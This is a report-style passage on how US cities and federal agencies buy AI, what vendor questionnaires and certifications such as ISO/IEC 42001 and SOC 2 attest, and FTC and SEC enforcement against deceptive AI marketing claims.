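Some city employees who took part in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) praised "good vendors" who answered openly, but many more of the stories were about vendors that would not give basic information, change their contract terms or reduce a risk the city had identified. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they did not complete a fact sheet. Cities went ahead with many of the purchases anyway.

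That last finding matters most for prediction. If a city buys as readily from vendors that refuse to answer as from those that answer, vendors lose nothing by refusing, and a refusal doesn't distinguish a vendor with something to hide from one protecting its designs. Some vendors also added AI to products the city had already bought, so those additions never went through a questionnaire. The study predates both OMB memoranda and much of the coalition's growth, and cities may have become firmer since. It also relies on employees' accounts, and people tend to remember difficult vendors.

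*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that agencies struggled to interpret vendors' answers on the GovAI fact sheet. The form has 23 open questions, which vendors can easily answer with principles. For example, a vendor could answer "How do you ensure human oversight?" with a paragraph about its values. A question such as "Which payments can leave without approval under the default settings?" would require a specific answer, and a false one would be easy to expose.

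*How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analyses more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Only 5.3% of the provisions concerned transparency and 2.4% fairness and accountability, while 77% were boilerplate.

These percentages are hard to interpret because they count provisions, not contracts. In a contract with 40 provisions, 2.4% is about one provision. The total would be the same if every contract had one well-written fairness clause or if a few had many and most had none. The analysis does show that the typical provision is copied from a standard text. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more, so a contract signed without an audit right can go without one for that long.

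### Bargaining power

A requirement that many buyers share can change which choice is most profitable for a vendor. Suppose the approval step would cost the payroll vendor $40,000 to build. One buyer, whose contract is worth $50,000 in profit, insists on it and has a one-in-five chance of discovering that it is missing. If discovery means losing the contract, the vendor's expected loss from not building the step is $10,000. A vendor that cared only about money would sign the clause without building the step.

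If ten such buyers have the same clause, the vendor's expected loss is $100,000, and building the step becomes the cheaper choice. If the ten also share their audit findings and would all leave if one of them found the gap, the expected loss rises to about $446,000, because the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Shared clauses help small buyers mainly by combining the value of their contracts. If no buyer audits, the expected loss is zero however many of them have the clause.

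Governments can also pool their buying, with one state negotiating a contract that others adopt without running their own bidding process. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can lock many jurisdictions into the same poor terms, although a good audit clause would spread just as easily.

Even the federal government, the largest buyer, has to compromise. GSA dropped an earlier demand for a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA also capped what contractors may owe for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. The software company Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Some of these changes removed bad terms, and civil-liberties groups welcomed several of them. However, a city of 50,000 people has far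 less to offer a large vendor in return for contract changes than the federal government does.

Small vendors do much of the work these requirements create. If 40 customers a year each send a different questionnaire that takes 20 hours to complete, the vendor spends 800 hours on them, or nearly half of one employee's time. A large competitor has a team for such forms and may have enough bargaining power to refuse them. One shared form would remove most of this work, which is a good reason to support the fact sheet even for people who doubt its answers. Small vendors also get questions they cannot answer. For example, a vendor that rents its model can only pass on what the laboratory has published about training data, so a buyer who scores that answer is scoring the laboratory rather than the vendor.

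OMB has withdrawn its government-wide software security rules and left each agency to validate its own vendors, according to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Memoranda*. A vendor that built a safeguard only because buyers required it has less reason to maintain it once the requirement is withdrawn.

### What a certificate attests

Most buyers cannot afford to audit every vendor, and most vendors could not host an audit for every buyer. A certificate lets many buyers rely on one inspection, so the certificate's scope matters a great deal.

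ISO/IEC 42001, the standard SAP has met for some of its products, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews by which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation decides which of the standard's controls apply to it and justifies any omissions in a "statement of applicability". An outside certification body reviews the documents, interviews staff and samples records, and normally returns every year in a three-year cycle.

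A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a service provider's controls, although vendors often advertise it as a certification. The accountants use criteria written by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity", meaning that the system processes data completely and accurately. For a Type 1 report, the accountants assess the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months, and they list the tests and any exceptions they found.

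For the principle "humans stay in control", an ISO auditor might check that the vendor has a procedure for deciding when its AI needs human approval, that someone is responsible for it, and that recent projects followed it. SOC 2 accountants might check that only authorised users can approve a payment. Neither would normally plant 50 wrong corrections to see how many the clerks catch.

A vendor that uses another company's AI model can leave its suppliers' controls out of its SOC 2 examination. The report can then describe the vendor's servers in detail but include no test of the laboratory that processes every question. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. If the approval setting is on that list, the buyer is responsible for keeping a human in control.

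The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor. In New York, one bias auditor declared that tools had "passed" with almost no demographic data, and a careless certification body could mislead buyers in the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 vendors, 79% of those with outside proof of a bias test had run one, because only 10% of the 700 vendors without a test could obtain the proof. If careless auditors gave proof to half of the 700, the figure would fall to 270 out of 620, or 44%. That is the figure for a buyer who accepts any auditor's signature, but checking that the certification body is accredited and reading which tests the auditor ran may bring it closer to 79%.

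A fair test of whether certified vendors behave better would compare similar vendors, before and after certification, on the particular fault the certificate is supposed to prevent. Vendor size and press coverage would distort a simple count of failures, as they do for vulnerability policies. For ISO/IEC 42001, the measure might be the share of AI features released without a risk assessment, which an auditor can count. The number of wrong payslip explanations would be a worse measure because it depends on much that the standard doesn't cover.

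## Consumer-protection and securities enforcement

Regulators give some protection to buyers who never audit a vendor. They can investigate a false claim, order the company to stop making it and sometimes obtain refunds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main regulator of advertising in the United States. One of its latest AI cases, which ended in August 2026, concerned a product that turned out to consist of mailing lists.

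From 2023 Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company, offered small businesses a service called Active Listening. Cox said AI picked out useful conversations near phones, televisions and smart speakers, so that a plumber could advertise to people nearby who had just mentioned a leak. According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, the service used no voice data. Cox resold email lists from data brokers at a large markup, and only a fraction of the people on them lived near the customer.

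Cox's sales material for Active Listening asked customers, "Where do you want us to listen?" When some doubted that the service could do this, Cox coached its staff to name Amazon, Google and Samsung as sources. When others asked whether it was legal, Cox replied that people had opted in by accepting the terms of their apps and devices. The FTC rejected that argument because it does not regard clicking through compulsory terms as consent to such an invasive service. It added that Active Listening would have broken the law if it had worked as advertised.

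A small firm called MindSift supplied the service, which Cox sold under its own name. According to the FTC, another small firm, 1010 Digital Works, gave Cox an assurance to pass on to customers that all the data came from people who had "explicitly opted in". The agency charged Cox with deceiving its customers and charged both suppliers with giving Cox the means to do so. A vendor should therefore check its model supplier's claims before repeating them, because customers rely on the vendor's word.

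Cox must pay $880,000 and the two suppliers $25,000 each. The money will go to Cox's customers. The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August, more than two years after the sales presentations described in the complaint. PPC Land (2026) reports that the orders last 20 years and that each breach can bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

### What makes a claim deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The test for deception dates from a 1983 policy statement (summarised in FTC, 2016). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they buy or do.

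The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC does not have to show that a claim misled a particular customer. Sayyed (2026) writes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the company's reason for making the claim does not matter either. A vendor can therefore break the law with a statement it sincerely believes.

Companies also need evidence for objective claims before they publish them. The reasoning is that readers take a factual claim to mean the company has grounds for it. A vendor that invents an accuracy figure breaks this rule even if later tests show the figure was right.

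Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, escapes enforcement because reasonable customers don't take it as a statement of fact. Sayyed's examples include "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". The FTC also does not usually pursue subjective claims or honestly stated opinions, since they can't be proven false.

The payroll vendor might publish three sentences that fare very differently under these rules.

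| Sentence on the vendor's website | What the FTC would need to show |
|---|---|
| "Our AI is fair and transparent" | That reasonable customers read it as a factual claim, for example that the vendor tests for bias, and that this claim is false or lacks evidence |
| "We never train AI on your payroll data" | That the vendor did train on it |
| "Our assistant answers 98% of payslip questions correctly" | That the vendor had no adequate test when it published the figure |

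A vendor's AI principles are the hardest of its statements for the FTC to challenge. If the wording doesn't make a clear factual claim, the FTC needs outside evidence of how customers understand it, such as a survey. The FTC would have a much easier case if the vendor had added a specific statement under the principle, such as "we test for bias every quarter."

The data-use commitment is an express claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. But the vendor could literally keep this promise while its model supplier trains on the same data. The FTC's policy also covers omissions of information that customers need to avoid being misled. A warning in the contract might not help the vendor, because fine print does not correct a prominent claim that gives the opposite impression.

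The accuracy figure is the most useful of the three to a buyer. The law requires the vendor to have evidence for the 98% already, so the test behind it should exist, and a buyer can ask to see it. A vendor that can't produce the test has probably either broken the rule or kept poor records.

### Whether business customers are protected

The FTC treats businesses as consumers when someone deceives them, and most of the defendants described here sold mainly to organisations. It judges a claim by its effect on the company's intended audience, so it may expect a bank with a technical purchasing team to recognise more misleading claims than a shop with five staff. Sellers of products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge already have a market incentive to be honest, so the FTC examines their practices closely before issuing a complaint. Payroll software usually has none of these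 traits, so this step before a complaint is less likely to apply to it.

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. A deceived customer has to sue for breach of contract or under a state law, and some state laws exclude large companies. In Texas, a business with assets of $25 million or more can't sue under the main consumer-protection statute, though the state's attorney general can still act. The employee with the wrong payslip has less direct recourse than the customer, because the vendor made its claims to the employer.

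### Claims about what a product can do

Evolv sells AI weapons scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums, and advertised that the scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that someone carried into a school and used to stab a student, and had flagged laptops and water bottles. After the school raised the scanners' sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached about 50%.

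A scanner can catch almost every weapon if it stops almost everyone, so Evolv's claims about detecting weapons and avoiding false alarms meant little separately. Buyers of any product that sorts people or documents should ask for its rates of missed detections and false alarms at the same setting.

The Israeli company accessiBe sold website owners a plug-in that it said would use AI to make any site meet the main international accessibility guidelines. According to the FTC's January 2025 complaint, the plug-in failed on basic elements such as menus, headings and images. The agency also alleged that accessiBe had presented reviews as independent when it had connections to the reviewers. False claims about accessibility put website owners at risk as well as disabled users, who may sue the owners of inaccessible sites.

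DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer". It sold mostly to individuals but also offered to check small firms' websites for legal violations. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay paid $193,000.

### Accuracy figures

Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had put its accuracy on general text at 53%, barely better than chance. The company had developed the model using academic writing, but customers also used it on marketing copy and other ordinary prose. An accuracy figure can be right for one kind of text and badly misleading for another, so buyers need to know what kind of text the vendor tested as well as the score.

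Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024.

Proving a very low error rate takes a lot of checking. By the 3/n rule, which also applies to data-leak tests that find no leaks, a company that wanted 95% confidence in a severe-error rate below one in 100,000 would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If a clinician spent five minutes on each, the work would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full time. A vendor might need less clinician time if software did most of the checking, but the result would then depend on how often the software misses errors.

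### Has a general ethical principle ever failed?

None of these cases is based on a general ethical principle. The closest is the case against IntelliVision, which made facial-recognition software for products such as home security systems. The company advertised that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on millions of faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for its claim about bias and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and software-generated variants of those images.

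IntelliVision's claim concerned an ethical value, but it could be tested because the company said a specific quantity was zero. If it had written that it was "committed to fairness", the FTC would have had a much weaker basis for a case, even though the software would have been the same.

US courts have drawn a similar line in cases brought for investors. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders by promoting its code of ethics while its chief executive was breaking it, holding that such a code is inherently aspirational. In 2024 a judge dismissed claims based on general security assurances that SolarWinds, a vendor of network-management software, had made in press releases and blog posts before a serious breach, because the assurances were puffery. But the judge allowed the SEC to pursue the company over a statement on its website that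 described specific password and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false.

The SolarWinds statement, which the company published for customers, was much like a vendor's responsible-AI page. The SEC argued that investors could rely on it too.

Regulators and applicants who challenge unfair treatment itself usually rely on anti-discrimination laws, as in the suit against Workday. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that its AI lending model disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants and that the company had not tested the model properly. That case did not depend on whether Earnest had published anything about fairness.

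### Promises about data

The FTC was enforcing companies' promises about data use before it began policing their claims about AI. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had kept those photos and had used some customers' photos to develop facial-recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had developed with them.

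Having to delete a model can cost a company far more than a refund. The sanction is weaker for a vendor that rents its model, because the vendor may have no model of its own to delete, and the supplier that trained on the data may not have made the promise.

### What companies told investors

Securities law protects investors, so a false claim about a product can lead to a case even if no customer complains. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first two cases over claims about AI, both against investment advisers that served individuals. Delphia had told clients that it used AI to analyse their data when choosing investments, but it had not built that capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

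Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a system that took drive-through orders by voice, is closer to the ordinary vendor. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had failed to tell investors that the speech technology in its early systems belonged to another company. Presto had also claimed that its own later version removed the need for staff to take orders, when people still had to step in on the great majority of them. A buyer could have asked who made the model and how often a person had to correct it.

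| Company | Who bought the product | Payment | Other main duties or sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and its two suppliers | Small businesses | $930,000 | Make no false claims about voice data, consent or location |
| Evolv | Schools, hospitals, stadiums | None | Let some schools cancel their contracts |
| accessiBe | Website owners | $1 million | Have evidence before claiming compliance |
| Workado | People and businesses checking texts | None | Have evidence for accuracy claims, and notify customers |
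| IntelliVision | Makers of security products | None | Test properly before claiming accuracy or lack of bias |
| Pieces | Hospitals | None | Explain its accuracy measures and disclose known risks |
| Everalbum | App users, and businesses for facial recognition | None | Delete the photos and models |
| Delphia | Individual investors | $225,000 | Censure and an order to stop |
| Global Predictions | Individual investors | $175,000 | Censure and an order to stop |
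| Presto | Restaurants | None | An order to stop |

Six of the ten rows show no payment. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking an existing order or a specific rule. The main consequences for a first offender are often the investigation, the publicity and years of supervision.

### The Rytr reversal

The FTC has also withdrawn an AI order. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, which sells a writing assistant, to stop offering a feature that generated customer reviews, alleging that the reviews contained details unrelated to anything the user had typed. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. In December 2025 the agency set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

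The reversal is weak evidence that the FTC has become more tolerant of false advertising. The agency had initially objected mainly that Rytr supplied a tool its users could misuse. Eight months later, under the same chairman, the FTC applied the same theory, that a company can be liable for supplying the means to deceive, to Cox's two suppliers, which had provided false sales claims that have no honest use.

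### The proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July, would apply deception law to some vague marketing language. The draft describes how the agency interprets existing law. It responds to President Trump's December 2025 order that the FTC explain how Section 5 applies to state laws requiring companies to alter AI outputs.

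According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), customers reasonably expect the best answer the technology allows, because AI companies present their products as helpful and capable. A company that steers answers towards some other goal without telling customers may therefore deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. It may avoid deception by making clear that its model has other priorities. Ordinary hallucinations don't count as deception, because they result from technical limits.

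The FTC (2026) said Colorado's AI law seemed to force companies to alter their models' output for ideological reasons, and suggested that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict. Tech Policy Press reports that Colorado had by then repealed and revised its statute to judge bias by existing civil-rights laws.

Sayyed accepts that AI companies must tell the truth about their products, but argues that the FTC has attributed to them a promise that none of them made. The FTC inferred one industry-wide claim from different companies' slogans, most of which its own policy would class as puffery. Its main evidence about customers was a figure suggesting that, more than 90% of the time, they accept AI answers without checking them. That may show that customers rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what goals they think the developer trained the model to pursue.

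He also objects that the FTC applied its principle selectively. Its examples of deceptive steering include "equity" and avoiding unequal outcomes between groups, but it exempts refusals on cybersecurity grounds, which also frustrate the user's request. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) criticizes the agency for not identifying a single deceived consumer, and notes that in 2004 the agency declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". All but one of the examples in the proposal are hypothetical, according to the law firm BCLP (2026).

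Digital-rights groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal on free-speech grounds. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) argues that developers can't make a useful model without choosing which answers to prefer, so there is no neutral version against which to measure distortion. Yet the groups accept that the FTC has ample authority over AI companies' marketing claims, security promises and data practices. The International Center for Law & Economics knew of no state AI law that would force a company to violate the FTC Act. The libertarian Cato Institute was more sympathetic to the proposal on state laws, which it thinks may interfere with developers' speech. Twenty-one attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), also filed comments.

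Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Even a final version would be guidance that courts need not follow.

The critics have the better argument about slogans, but the proposal contains a useful idea. Sayyed suggests limiting the theory to things that someone can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to use or followed a stated constraint. Suppose an employer asks its payroll vendor to instruct the assistant to discourage complaints about pay. An employee who asks "Was I underpaid?" would get an answer with a hidden purpose, and would surely want to know. If the vendor had promised that the assistant answers only from the payslip and the employment contract, the hidden instruction would break that promise, and the vendor's records would show it.

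### Europe and Britain

European regulators have fewer cases of this kind. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, closed an investigation into the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot's answers may be false. The authority had objected to a missing warning rather than a false claim.

Since April 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. The FTC can usually impose only much weaker penalties for a first offence. But the British power protects only consumers, so a company that buys payroll software must rely on separate rules against misleading advertising to businesses.

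### Why a count of cases is not a rate

Enforcement cases show that regulators considered some vendors' specific claims false, but they don't show how many vendors made such claims. Nearly all the companies settled, and the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company broke the law before it issues a complaint. The alleged facts are often detailed and documented, as in the Cox case, but in most cases no judge tested the evidence.

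Suppose that 10,000 vendors make factual claims about their AI and regulators bring five sound cases a year. Those five cases would be consistent with either 100 or 1,000 of the claims being false. If 1,000 were false, each would have a 0.5% chance of leading to a case in any year. In the earlier example of a vendor weighing a false promise, lying was profitable as long as the chance of exposure was below 10%. Regulators alone would therefore not deter that vendor, and most of the deterrent would have to come from customers.

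Regulators also choose cases they can prove. They can use independent tests to show that an accuracy figure is false, but would struggle to prove that a company broke a commitment to "human-centred AI". The lack of cases about principles therefore reflects how the law works, and is not evidence to buyers that companies keep their principles more faithfully than their accuracy claims.

### Does enforcement make vendors vaguer?

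If the law punishes specific claims and ignores vague ones, a careful lawyer may advise a vendor to remove figures from its public statements and keep the slogans. The law firm Steptoe (2026), commenting on the July proposal, advises companies to consider whether their public statements on accuracy match what their models are designed to do. A company can fix a mismatch by changing either the model or the statement, and changing the statement is easier. Steptoe also suggests documenting decisions about how to steer a model, which would at least leave records for an auditor.

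Some of this vagueness would help buyers, because the specific claims that remained would be more reliable. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 vendors test for bias. If 200 of those 300 and 200 of the other 700 advertise "we test for bias every quarter", half of the 400 vendors making the claim do the test. If enforcement then leads 180 of the false advertisers and 20 of the honest ones to drop the claim, 180 of the remaining 200, or 90%, do the test.

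The harm comes if honest vendors remove the sentence too. If only 60 of the 300 kept it, buyers could still trust it, but they couldn't tell the other 240 from vendors that don't test. Small vendors may be the most likely to remove it, since they have less money for lawyers and for studies to support the claim.

Nobody seems to have measured which of these effects is larger. The securities filings that Karasan studied are slightly reassuring, because reports of AI already in use became more common despite the legal risk of a false statement. Researchers could test this more directly by using archived web pages to compare the accuracy figures that makers of AI-text detectors published before and after the Workado case, then doing the same for vendors in a category that regulators had left alone.

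A buyer does not have to wait for the result, because a vendor that has removed "98%" from its website may still be willing to give the figure in a questionnaire, along with the test used to produce it.
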